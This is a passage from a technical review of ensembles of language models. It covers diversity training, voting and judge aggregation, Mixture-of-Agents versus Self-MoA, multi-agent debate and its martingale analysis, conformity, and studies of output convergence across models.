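At λ = 0 the members train independently. At λ = 1 the loss depends only on the error of their average, and the ensemble trains as if it were one large model. Suppose the true value is 1 and two members predict 1 + d and 1 − d. Their average is correct, and the loss is (1 − λ)d². Below λ = 1, training shrinks d. At λ = 1 the loss is zero for any d, so predictions of 101 and −99 have the same loss as two predictions of 1. Above λ = 1 the loss falls without limit as d grows, so training keeps pushing the members apart.

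In Reeve and Brown's experiments with ensembles of 100 small networks, error on new data typically fell at first as λ rose, then climbed sharply as λ neared 1. Error on the training data kept falling, a sign of overfitting. Reeve and Brown also prove, for a simplified kind of network, that the best λ is always below 1 when the data contain noise.

*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) found the same weakness in larger networks. The paper compared independent training with joint training (λ = 1) on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for eight combinations of network design and ensemble size. Independent training did better in all eight. For example, five small residual networks reached 68.1% accuracy when trained separately and 62.7% when trained together.

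Jointly trained members shift their predictions in opposite directions, as in the example with d. This inflates the measured diversity without adding information. On numerical tasks, subtracting a constant from each member's predictions removed about half of the measured diversity and left the ensemble's predictions unchanged. Removing some members at test time also harmed the ensemble far more than usual, because the remaining members' errors no longer cancelled.

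Abe and colleagues tested weaker and stronger rewards for diversity in 574 ensembles of image classifiers, using four measures of diversity. Rewarding diversity improved 73% of small-network ensembles. It made 61% of large-network ensembles worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. Penalising diversity left most large-network ensembles as good as before or better. The same pattern appeared on ImageNet, where accuracy was 71.5% with ordinary training and 70.2% with the strongest reward for diversity.

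They attribute this to large classifiers already being right and confident about most images. A training objective can't confine disagreement to future mistakes, because that would require knowing where they will occur. Suppose three members each give the right answer a probability of 0.98. The only way to make them disagree is to make at least one of them worse. If one falls to 0.60, the average falls to about 0.85 and the ensemble's cross-entropy rises from 0.02 to 0.16. This problem can be avoided when members predict an unbounded number, because an overestimate can cancel an underestimate, and large ensembles on such tasks did benefit from encouraged diversity.

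These experiments predate most work on ensembles of language models, and the networks were tiny by current standards. The argument should carry over to easy benchmarks, where a language model is nearly always right. It is weaker for hard problems, where there are more mistakes to spread across the members.

Direct tests on language models have found neither the harm nor much benefit. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tried negative-correlation training with three measures of difference between the members' token probabilities. None was significantly better or worse than random seeds at predicting text unlike the training data. Making the members' internal representations less alike, which had helped with images, didn't beat random seeds either. Yunis scored token prediction, so these results don't show how such training would affect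 a vote on final answers.

In *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models*, Chakrabarti and Balachundhar (2025) report a more positive result. They ran two, four or eight adapters in parallel on Qwen2.5-0.5B and penalised similarity between the adapters' internal activations. A learned weighting blends these activations before the model produces a token, so in this reference's terms the system is one member, not an ensemble. When they chose the best number of adapters for each task, scores on benchmarks of invented or misleading content rose by an average of 14.6%.

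The best absolute scores on the three HaluEval tasks, which ask whether a text contains invented content, were only 0.45 to 0.52, and guessing yes or no would get about 0.5. A single adapter scored best on three of the four tests of factual knowledge. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar take this as a sign that decorrelation reduces noise in what a model already represents but does not supply missing facts.

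### Reinforcement learning for varied reasoning

Reinforcement learning can reward variety without training separate members. The pass@k training described earlier does so indirectly. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) reward variety explicitly with MultiRole-R1, their method in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*.

The model first proposes roles with conflicting views on a question and writes several lines of reasoning for each. For every role, Wang and colleagues keep the most common answer, then join the reasoning of three roles into one long text. They fine-tune the model on 2,700 such texts, so that it learns to work through several perspectives before answering. In the reinforcement-learning stage, each text earns

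R = δ × accuracy + (1 − δ) × diversity

where δ sets how much accuracy counts. The training compares each text's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. If every answer in the group is correct, accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one, and the diversity term decides which answers become more likely.

The diversity score measures variety of vocabulary, structure and discourse within a text. It doesn't measure whether separate samples reach different answers, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more varied answers to vote on. The next table shows accuracy with and without this part of the reward for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

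| Test | Qwen-7B, accuracy only | Qwen-7B, with diversity | Llama-8B, accuracy only | Llama-8B, with diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions about people | 94.3% | 94.5% | 94.5% | 95.6% |
| Survey opinions by country | 47.2% | 49.1% | 48.6% | 49.1% |
| Ethical judgements | 69.5% | 66.8% | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| Cultural inference | 70.8% | 70.9% | 69.3% | 71.5% |
| Commonsense | 69.4% | 66.9% | 73.7% | 75.1% |
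| Grade-school maths | 85.6% | 87.4% | 87.5% | 89.8% |

Llama improved on all six tests, by 1.3 points on average, while Qwen's gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Wang and colleagues report much larger improvements for the whole method, such as 14.1% on the kinds of task used in training, so most of that improvement comes from the multi-role fine-tuning and the ordinary accuracy reward. Some of it could be due to longer reasoning, since making the untrained models reason for longer, from several perspectives, also raised most of their scores.

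### Errors inherited from the base model

Specialised members that share base weights probably keep many of the base model's errors, though none of these experiments measured how many. An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a base model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, and two adapters each correct 60 of those errors, chosen independently, without introducing new ones. About 12 corrections will overlap, so both members still fail on about 192 questions. Each member is 76% accurate, and the accuracy-adjusted correlation between them is 0.74, even though their corrections were independent. Each member is right where the other is wrong on only 4.8% of the questions.

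A correlation of 0.74 wouldn't prove shared ancestry, since some of Ali's pairs from different developers were just as correlated. A better test would be to take the questions the base model consistently gets wrong and count how often both specialised members still choose its wrong answer. The comparison would be two members of similar accuracy built on different bases.

The number of errors that remain after fine-tuning should depend on the training data. Fine-tuning on medical text can correct a medical error if the text contains the right information, but it is unlikely to correct a mistaken date in legal history. Multiagent fine-tuning could strengthen some errors. When the vote on a training problem is wrong, every generator whose first answer matched the vote trains on that answer, and the critics can learn to support it.

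## How answers are combined: voting, selection, synthesis and debate

With the same set of answers, an ensemble can score above or below its best member, depending on how those answers are combined. Suppose three members answer 100 yes-or-no questions. All three are right on 40 questions, two on another 20, only one on another 20, and none on the last 20. The best member gets 68 right and the others 56 each, so the average is 60.

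| Aggregator | Right on the 40 split questions | Total | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality vote | 20 | **60** | −8 |
| Always the best member's answer | 28 | **68** | 0 |
| A judge that picks correctly three times in four | 30 | **70** | +2 |
| A perfect verifier | 40 | **80** | +12 |

A plurality vote picks the answer with the most votes, even if it has less than half of them. It needs only the final answers, but they have to be comparable, so it suits numbers and option letters better than essays. A judge, usually another language model, reads the candidates and picks the one it rates highest. A verifier tests the candidates directly, for example by running a program's test suite.

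A synthesiser is a model that reads all the answers and writes a new one. It can therefore score above 80 in this example by solving a question that every member missed, or below 40 by getting questions wrong that every member got right. In a debate, the members read each other's answers and revise their own, usually before a final vote.

### Weighting the votes

A weighted vote gives more accurate members more influence. For yes-or-no questions and independent errors, the best weight for a member with accuracy p is

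weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A vote from a member with accuracy p multiplies the odds in favour of an answer by p/(1 − p), so the votes can be added if each is weighted by ln(p/(1 − p)). Members with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% get weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weaker members together cannot outvote the strongest, so the weighted vote scores 90%, while an equal vote scores 79.2%. With accuracies of 70%, 65% and 65%, the weights are 0.85, 0.62 and 0.62. The two weaker members can now outvote the strongest, and the weighted vote scores 74.1%, which is better than any member alone.

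These weights give too much influence to members that share mistakes. Two copies of one model would get twice the influence of a single copy for the same information. This is one reason a weaker model in Ali's pairs sometimes helped only when its weight was so small that it could only break ties.

### Mixture-of-Agents and Self-MoA

Junlin Wang and colleagues introduced Mixture-of-Agents in 2024. Several different models, the proposers, each answer a query, and another model uses the query and all their answers to write a combined response. This step can repeat in layers, with several models rewriting the answers before the last model writes the final response. Mixture-of-Agents set records on instruction-following benchmarks, and much of the later work focused on making the proposers more varied.

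In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether that variety was responsible. Their version, Self-MoA, keeps the synthesiser and its prompt but replaces the different proposers with repeated samples from the best one. They ran both versions on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4-based judge compares each response with one written by GPT-4. Scores are win rates corrected for the judge's preference for longer answers.

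| System | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average of the six proposers | 37.3% |
| Best proposer, WizardLM-2-8x22B | 53.1% |
| Mixture-of-Agents, one answer from each proposer | 59.1% |
| Self-MoA, six samples from WizardLM | **65.7%** |

Combining six samples from the mixture's best member improved on that member's score by 12.6 points, while the mixture improved on it by 6, so the mixture's gain doesn't show that diversity helped. Wang and colleagues found in an earlier, similar comparison that several models did better than one. Li and colleagues suspect that the earlier test used a weaker model as its single proposer.

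Their next experiment used three models, each the best of the three on a different benchmark: Qwen2-7B-Instruct on MMLU, a coding model on CRUX (predicting the inputs and outputs of short programs) and a maths model on MATH. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was also the synthesiser in every ensemble below.

| System | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model for the task | 66.2% | 49.5% | **69.6%** |
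| Two samples from each model | 67.9% | 42.9% | 64.4% |
| Best of 13 mixtures for the task | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Six samples from the task's best model | **69.0%** | **50.8%** | 68.4% |

On CRUX and MATH, all 13 mixtures did worse than the right specialist alone. On MATH, even synthesising six samples from the maths model gave a lower score than taking a single answer from it. The synthesiser solves only 53.8% of these problems on its own and evidently turned some correct solutions into wrong ones. With the maths model as synthesiser, the score was 69.8%.

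To separate the effects of quality and diversity, Li and colleagues measured about 70 sets of proposers on each benchmark, varying both the models and the sampling temperature. They fitted

ensemble accuracy = α × quality + β × diversity + constant

where quality is the proposers' average accuracy and diversity is the Vendi score of their outputs, each measured in standard deviations.

| Benchmark | α (quality) | β (diversity) | Variation explained |
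|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.6 points | 1.8 points | 77% |
| CRUX | 4.5 points | 1.4 points | 69% |
| MATH | 4.7 points | 2.8 points | 76% |

Both coefficients are positive on every benchmark, so at a given average accuracy, more varied proposals went with better results. But more variety usually meant adding a model that was worse at the task. The ratio of α to β also depends on which models Li and colleagues chose, since quality would have varied little in a pool of equally good models.

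Mixing models sometimes won. When Li and colleagues pooled the three benchmarks without labelling each question's source, two of the 13 mixtures beat six samples from the coding model, which had the best overall average. The margins were only 0.17 and 0.35 points, and picking the two best of 13 results favours the mixtures. Self-MoA's headline advantage of 3.8 points on the same pool comes from a version that was given each question's benchmark and used the right specialist model, so it includes the benefit of perfect routing.

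The other case more cleanly tests the effect of the second model's accuracy. After combining 30 samples from Qwen2-7B-Instruct on MMLU, they added answers from a second model. Adding answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is about as accurate as Qwen, raised the combined accuracy by around 2 points. Adding answers from the coding model, which is about 5 points less accurate, lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

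Some of the Self-MoA ensembles, despite the name, used one model to propose answers and another to combine them. The highest MMLU score in the paper, 71.3%, came from six Llama samples that Qwen synthesised. Six Qwen samples scored 69.0% with the same synthesiser, and three samples from each model scored 70.7%. Self-MoA also works with a single model in both roles, raising the AlpacaEval scores of two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 by 1.8 and 2.6 points.

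### How good a selector has to be

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, proposed a threshold for when a mixed ensemble is worth having. They measure a selector's quality, s, by how far it gets from the members' average score to the oracle score:

ensemble score = mean + s × (oracle − mean)

A selector that picks at random has s = 0, and a perfect one has s = 1. The ensemble beats the best model when s is above

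s* = (best − mean) / (oracle − mean)

In the example with 100 questions, the mean is 0.60, the oracle 0.80 and the best member 0.68, so s* = (0.68 − 0.60)/(0.80 − 0.60) = 0.4. The judge that is right three times in four is above this threshold, with s = 0.5, while the vote is below it, with s = 0.

Always taking the best member's answer gives s = 0.4 here, exactly the threshold. The formula restates the definition of lift, but it shows how much judging skill a given ensemble needs. Suppose we add a fourth member that is only 52% accurate but correctly answers four questions that the others all missed. The mean falls to 0.58, the oracle rises to 0.84, and s* falls slightly to 0.38. A weak member need not increase the judging skill required if it adds enough new correct answers.

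The value of s depends on both the selector and the ensemble. In the table of ten questions near the start, majority voting has s = 1 in the arrangement where it scored 8 and s = −0.5 in the one where it scored 4. A judge's s measured on one set of models therefore may not hold for another.

Maryanskyy and colleagues use the threshold to explain why Mixture-of-Agents and Self-MoA seemed to conflict. They assume that synthesis blends answers instead of selecting among them, which would make s about zero and reduce a mixed ensemble to its members' average. The AlpacaEval results contradict this, since the proposers averaged 37.3% and their synthesis reached 59.1%. On MATH, the proposers in the even mixture averaged 59.1%, their synthesis scored 64.4% and the best model scored 69.6%. These scores fit a synthesiser with some ability to select, but not enough to exceed the threshold.

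A more serious weakness is the assumption that repeated samples from one model give a selector nothing to choose between. Many reasoning tasks violate it, including Park and colleagues' competition maths problems, where the oracle accuracy of 32 samples was 22 points above the accuracy of one. If we allow the homogeneous ensemble an oracle score of its own, and assume that the selector is equally good with both ensembles, the threshold becomes

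s* = (best − mean) / (gap of the mixed ensemble − gap of the homogeneous one)

where each gap is that ensemble's oracle score minus its mean. Suppose three samples from the best model have a mean of 0.68 and an oracle of 0.78. The mixed ensemble now needs s above 0.08/(0.20 − 0.10) = 0.8, twice the original threshold. If the samples' oracle is 0.80 or higher, no selector makes the mixture the better choice.

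### The 42-task experiment

Maryanskyy and colleagues tested their account on 42 tasks, six each in coding, creative writing, ethics and policy, maths and logic, reasoning, science and summarisation. Each ensemble had three members. In the versions that used judges, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3 compared the answers in pairs. A Bradley–Terry model then ranked the answers by giving each a strength, where an answer with strength a beats one with strength b with probability a/(a + b).

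The score is how often the final answer beat a single answer from Claude Opus, counting a tie as half a win. The first column of results comes from the original judges, and the second from Gemini 2.0 Flash and GLM-5, which had not taken part in the selection.

| Members | Aggregator | Original judges | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | Judges | 0.929 | 0.726 |
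| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Three samples from Opus | Judges | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Vote by the members | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Synthesis by Sonnet | 0.179 | 0.312 |

With the same three models, the result ranged from 0.179 to 0.810 depending on the aggregator. Changing the judges left the order largely the same but made the differences much smaller. The mixed ensemble's advantage over the Opus samples fell by 63%, judging's advantage over voting by 67%, and its advantage over synthesis by 53%.

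Much of the shrinkage probably comes from the original judges scoring their own choices. Suppose the three candidates and the Opus baseline are equally good, and the judges have a consistent taste unrelated to quality. Their favourite of the three will then have a win rate of 0.75 against the baseline. This inflation would not affect the Opus samples if the judges could hardly tell them apart. So the samples' score of 0.512 doesn't rule out a bias towards selected answers, although Maryanskyy and colleagues cite it as a sign that there is none.

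The judges also disagreed about whether mixing helped. Sonnet gave the mixture with GPT-5.4 a win rate of 0.958. DeepSeek gave the mixture 0.595, slightly less than the 0.619 it gave the Opus samples. The judges' agreement on this mixture was only slightly better than chance.

The independent judges may also miss differences in quality. The third, GPT-4o-mini, declared a tie in 99.6% of its comparisons, so the main figures exclude it. All three declared a tie in every comparison involving the Opus samples. Maryanskyy and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the samples were indistinguishable, but the tasks included stories and poems, where three samples from one model seldom match.

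The baseline is a single answer from Opus, which may not be the best model in the pool. If the judges prefer GPT-5.4's or Gemini's answers to Opus's, the ensemble could win by passing on the preferred model's answers, and a single call to that model would do as well. Maryanskyy and colleagues leave the comparison with the strongest model to future work, so the experiment doesn't measure lift over that model.

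Replacing a frontier model with Haiku, a much weaker model, raised the score. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that a weak answer makes the best one easier to spot. They did not plan this comparison in advance and treat it as exploratory.

Synthesis did badly here, although it had worked well on AlpacaEval. Sonnet wrote the final text in every synthesis, so the syntheses may have lost to Opus because Sonnet is the weaker writer. Having Sonnet answer alone, or synthesise three Opus answers, would test this, but the experiment included neither.

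### Debate and the vote it starts from

In the usual form of debate, every member first answers alone. Each then receives the question again with all the latest answers and their reasoning, and writes a revised answer. This repeats for a set number of rounds, and then the members vote. In sparse debate, each member sees only some of the others' answers, and in centralised debate, one member collects the answers and writes the update.

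A debate that ends in a vote already contains an ensemble that could have voted at the start. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured how much the discussion adds. They ran five copies of a model on seven benchmarks, with these average accuracies:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the first answers | **76.9%** | **72.4%** |
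| Debate for two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate for five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Centralised debate for two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Debate usually beat a single answer, but voting without debate did better than both. For Qwen, the whole difference between voting and two rounds of debate came from a set of simple arithmetic problems, where voting scored 99% and debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, both averaged about 73%. For Llama, voting beat debate on five of the seven benchmarks.

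Whether voting or debate scores higher can depend on how software extracts the final answers. When Choi and colleagues told models to put their final answer in a fixed format on GSM8K, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. With the extraction rules from an earlier debate paper, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. Some of debate's early successes may therefore have come from answers that were easier to parse.

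### The martingale argument

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model in which each member of the ensemble has an urn of coloured balls, and each colour stands for an answer. A member draws a ball at random, gives the matching answer and puts the ball back. After each round, it adds one ball of the matching colour for every answer it has just seen, including its own.

Suppose each of five members has six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. On average, three of the five answers will be right, so the expected belief after one round is (6 + 3)/(10 + 5), which is still 0.6. The actual belief can rise as high as 0.73 if all five answers are right, or fall as low as 0.40 if none is. A process whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale. If debate works this way, it doesn't change the average member's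 expected accuracy.

Before any discussion, a vote among five members with a belief of 0.6 in the correct answer is right 68.3% of the time. After one round, they all have the same urn, so an unlucky first round misleads all of them, and the vote is right 67.5% of the time. If the initial belief is 0.4, the vote's accuracy rises from 31.7% to 32.5%. In this model, debate slightly reduces both the benefit of voting on questions where it helps and the harm on questions where it hurts.

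The theorem's proof, in its main form, requires identical members that all see each other's answers. It also assumes that members only count answers. A member that recognises a valid proof in one answer has a reason to give that answer more weight than four bad guesses, but in the urn every answer adds one ball. Because the theorem assumes that arguments have no effect, it can't show that they have none.

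Choi and colleagues checked whether members' average accuracy stays level during real debates. It did on several benchmarks, such as professional medicine, where Qwen stayed at about 80% for five rounds. On formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. On arithmetic, Qwen averaged 81.4% answering alone but 54.0% in the first debate round reported. Losses that large do not look like neutral drift, and something in the debate seems to have made the members less accurate.

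They also tried to bias debate towards correct answers. When they stopped members from changing a correct answer, which requires the answer key, debate reached 82.9% after five rounds. A version that doesn't need the key, in which members keep an answer that matches the previous round's majority, reached about 76% after two rounds. This recovered most of what debate had lost, but still scored slightly below the plain vote.

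### How debate can gain

The expected belief in the right answer rises if right answers add more to the urn than wrong ones. Suppose members attach a confidence to each answer, and right answers add 0.8 of a ball on average while wrong ones add 0.4. The belief of 0.6 then rises to about 0.63 after one round. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected belief rises whenever more confident answers are more likely to be right and members weight them accordingly.

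Language models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train members to state their confidence accurately and to use the other members' stated confidence. They combined this training with the varied starting answers described earlier.

| Method | Qwen, MMLU | Qwen, GPQA | Llama, MMLU | Llama, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on five answers | 76.4% | 33.5% | 71.1% | 29.0% |
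| Ordinary debate | 72.7% | 33.9% | 68.0% | 31.6% |
| Debate from varied answers | 74.3% | 33.4% | 68.7% | 32.1% |
| The same, trained without the confidence reward | 75.2% | 35.3% | 70.0% | 35.0% |
| The same, trained with it | **76.9%** | **36.1%** | **71.3%** | **35.2%** |

The full method beat the vote in all four comparisons, but by only 0.5 and 0.2 points on MMLU. It gained 2.6 and 6.2 points on GPQA, which has harder science questions, though most of that gain remained without the confidence reward. The comparison is uneven because the vote used five samples from an untrained model, while the full method started with ten from a trained one. A vote among ten samples from the trained model would be a fairer baseline.

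On MMLU, debate with only the starting answers varied scored lower than voting for both Qwen and Llama. Zhu and colleagues' theorem about initial diversity assumes that starting with more distinct answers never makes debate less likely to succeed. That assumption can fail on an easy question, where replacing a duplicate of the right answer with a new wrong one can reduce a large majority to a narrow one. In their ordinary debates, the number of distinct first answers was barely correlated with the gain from debate (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

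Members of unequal accuracy can also produce a gain if the more accurate ones are harder to sway. If one member has a belief of 0.8 and another has 0.4, and each has ten balls, one exchange moves their expected beliefs to 0.77 and 0.43 and leaves the average at 0.6. If the better member starts with 40 balls instead, its belief falls only to 0.79, and the average rises to 0.61. If the worse member has the 40 balls, the average falls to 0.59. Choi and colleagues prove that the group's overall belief stays level when all members are equally easy to sway and see everyone's answers, even if their accuracies differ.

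There is some evidence that members respond to the content of arguments. In *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025) ran debates among four copies of Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500. When only one member was right at first, the final answer was right 64% of the time. A vote on the first answers would usually have failed on these questions. Part of the recovery is likely to be chance, since a model that normally solves a problem can get it wrong in the first round and right on another try.

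Yang, Yi and colleagues also gave voting and debate the same limit of 16 answers per question, and voting usually won. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.3% by voting over 16 answers, 80.2% with eight members debating for two rounds, and 76.0% with two members debating for eight rounds. Using more members and fewer rounds therefore gave better results. On the much harder AIME problems, debate sometimes beat voting with the smaller models. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, scored 8.9% with voting and 11.1% with debate, a difference of about one problem out of 60.

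### Debates between different models

The most obvious way to give debaters different beliefs is to use different models. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared debates among three different models with debates among three copies of one model. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and each score is an average over three benchmarks.

| Debate method | Input | Worst model, three copies | Mixed | Best model, three copies |
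|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | Text | 63.6% | **72.9%** | **72.9%** |
| One member told to oppose | Text | 45.9% | 62.4% | **66.2%** |
| Different reasoning methods | Text | 54.1% | 66.3% | **67.0%** |
| Ordinary debate | Text and images | 29.3% | 61.9% | **62.6%** |
| One member told to oppose | Text and images | 27.3% | **49.6%** | 46.0% |
| Different reasoning methods | Text and images | 26.3% | 58.3% | **63.2%** |

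Four of the six mixed ensembles fell between the worst and best homogeneous ones, one tied with the best, and one beat it. Li, Duan and colleagues conclude that mixing models mostly doesn't improve performance. But every mixed ensemble was at least four fifths of the way from the worst homogeneous result to the best. Mixing is therefore a reasonable way to avoid a poor result for someone who doesn't know which model is best for a task. If they do know, three copies of that model would usually do as well or better.

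Yang, Yi and colleagues found a similar result on MATH500 when they mixed Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B in debates. The debates were usually less accurate than Qwen alone but more accurate than either of the other two models alone.

Hangfan Zhang and colleagues found contrary evidence when they tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks in 2025. They agreed that debate among copies of one model often loses to self-consistency, but found that using different models consistently improved the debate methods. The two findings are compatible if the improvement is over a typical homogeneous debate, because the mixed ensembles in *M3MAD-Bench* would also beat that baseline. Lift is harder to achieve because it requires beating the best single model.

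Telling a member to disagree works less well than letting members disagree on their own. With Llama-3.1-8B, debate in which one member must oppose the other averaged 38.2% on seven text benchmarks, compared with 51.0% for a single answer and 53.9% for ordinary debate. The gap was much smaller with stronger models, which may be better at rejecting bad objections.

### How conformity removes disagreement

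Members of a debate often adopt the majority's answer, which would be sensible if the others had reached it independently. Suppose each of five members is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and four give one answer while the fifth gives the other. If their errors are independent, the odds are about 3.4 to 1 that the four are right. If the four answers all come from the same mistake or insight, they count as a single vote and the odds are even. A member that treats four samples from one model as four independent opinions will defer to the majority too easily.

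Once the dissenter changes its answer, the next round starts with unanimous answers that nothing in the discussion challenges. Zhu and colleagues cite Andrew Estornell and Yang Liu's earlier finding that debates without enough diversity quickly become static and settle on the initial majority. That may be why additional rounds helped so little in *M3MAD-Bench*, where accuracy levelled off or fluctuated, and slipped slightly on MATH.

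Li, Duan and colleagues also examined 100 failed debates by hand. In 65%, the members had reinforced each other's wrong assumptions. In another 17%, a correct answer had appeared during the debate but the aggregator missed it. The remaining 18% includes debates where a correct member gave in to a wrong consensus and debates that broke down through repetition or formatting problems. In this sample, debates failed less often because a member gave up a right answer than because nobody seriously disputed a wrong one. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often conformity corrected a mistaken member.

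Conformity does the most harm when a good selector comes after the debate. In the example with 100 questions, a perfect verifier choosing from the first answers gets 80 right. If every member adopts the majority's answer first, oracle accuracy and the verifier's score both drop to 60. A final vote would score 60 in either case. Giving the verifier the first answers along with the revised ones avoids the loss, though this leaves a few more answers to check.

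## Open-ended tasks: variety where no single answer is correct

Many requests, such as those for a slogan, an interpretation of a patient's case or a view on immigration, have no single correct answer. On these tasks, a verifier can't pick out a lone correct answer. Error correlation, rescue questions and lift are also undefined, because members' answers can't be scored as right or wrong.

Whether disagreement is useful depends on what the answers are for. Someone naming a product wants *coverage*, as many distinct, workable names as possible. A poet may want *novelty*, an idea unlike the usual ones. A researcher simulating a survey wants *representation*, answers in the same proportions as in the real population.

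Representation, coverage and novelty can conflict. Suppose 70% of a population holds view A, 20% holds B and 10% holds C. Ten answers split 7, 2 and 1 represent the population and cover all three views. Three answers, one per view, have the same coverage but make C look as common as A. Adding a view that nobody holds would increase novelty but make the answers less representative.

### Wording, ideas and the Artificial Hivemind

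An ensemble that returns "Time is a river that carries us away" and "the years flow past like a stream" has produced only one idea, even though the two sentences share hardly any words. "Time is a thief" would be a second idea. Embedding similarity can't cleanly distinguish a reworded idea from a new one.

The best-known study of this subject, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), used 100 real chatbot requests that allow many good answers, such as writing a metaphor about time or a motto for a social media page. It sampled 50 responses per request from each of more than 70 models, at temperature 1.0 with nucleus sampling at 0.9, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models.

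In one study, models repeated themselves and one another. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average cosine similarity among the model's 50 responses was above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word.

These numbers are far above the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues found between answers to different requests, but some of that gap is expected because any two sensible answers to one request share a topic, a language and usually a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter baseline, comparing answers to the same request that express different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

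Some convergence remains under the stricter test. Schaeffer and colleagues compare those shares with the original study's result under min-p sampling, 61% above 0.8, which is two to three times as high. The comparison is rough because the 61% seems to come from a chart that plots the average similarity for each request rather than the similarity of individual pairs.

When asked for a metaphor about time, models heavily favour one idea and use many others rarely. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each response compared time to. Of 2,150 responses from 43 of the original study's models, 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving, although that study's plot had seemed to show two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Among 15 mostly newer models, 81% of responses used a river. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

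It's still unclear whether people's answers would be more varied. People might also choose the river, which is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither study has a matched set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

The original study doesn't identify a cause either. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and contamination from model-written text as possible causes, and they leave open the roles of pretraining and alignment. They couldn't separate these factors because they compared finished models, which differ in all of them at once.

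The researchers also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses. Scores from reward models and language-model judges matched the average human rating less closely when responses were of similar quality. An aggregator that keeps only a judge's favourite may therefore discard responses that people like just as much.

### Sixteen models and 1.69 formulations

Vega-Barbas and colleagues chose psychotherapy cases because one case can support several defensible readings. Sixteen models from ten families each interpreted 15 invented cases, 30 times per case, at a temperature of 0.4. Each model had to pick one of ten therapeutic approaches, or a combination, and write 600 to 800 words in Spanish from that viewpoint.

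The sixteen models had an average Vendi score of 1.69, compared with 1.43 for sixteen runs of a single model. The single-model baseline was added as an afterthought, and its runs listed the ten approaches in different orders, which probably made them more varied. The difference of 0.26 therefore probably understates how much variety mixing models added.

The number of "voices" in a panel, as measured by the Vendi score, depends on which similarity we count as zero, so a score below two does not mean that the models had fewer than two perspectives between them. The published distances imply an average similarity of about 0.90 between two models' texts. If every pair in a panel had nearly that similarity, the Vendi score would be about 1.69. But texts with nothing of substance in common might still have a similarity of 0.7, close to what Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas with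 another embedding model. If we rescale the similarities so that 0.7 counts as zero, the panel's score rises to about 4.0 and the single model's to about 2.6. The mixed panel is more varied on either scale.

The embedding may also miss differences that matter to a therapist. The score averaged 1.64 in the quarter of runs where the models agreed most about the therapeutic approach, and 1.70 in the quarter where they agreed least. Vega-Barbas and colleagues infer that the fixed menu of approaches does not explain the convergence. Alternatively, the embedding may barely change when, say, a psychodynamic reading is replaced with a family-systems one.

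Cases written to allow several readings didn't score higher than the others. The measure may be insensitive, or those cases may have been less open than intended. Nobody independently checked how open they were.

The study didn't measure quality. Ministral 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o were most often the furthest from the rest, but their answers may have been useful minority readings or just worse ones. Which model is the outlier also depends on the other models in the panel. GPT-4o was the most distant in 67% of runs in an earlier panel of three models, but in only 20% with sixteen.

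### Recognisable models with overlapping ideas

Asking a model for one answer may miss ideas it would produce if asked for more. In *Reach Into The CHOIR*, Wigler and Tsfasman (2026) asked nine models for ranked lists of 25 answers to the same 100 requests. They repeated this with different prompts and temperatures, grouped similar items into concepts, and recorded how often each concept appeared and how high it ranked. Each model also answered under five long, invented personas.

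A simple classifier then assigned each of the 4,500 profiles made with personas to the closest average profile. It identified the model with an accuracy of 0.877, compared with 0.11 for guessing among nine models. Its accuracy for the persona was 0.101, below the 0.20 expected from guessing among five personas. This understates the effect of personas, because the larger differences between models obscured it. Within a single model, accuracy rose to 0.323, so personas did change the ideas, though much less than changing the model did.

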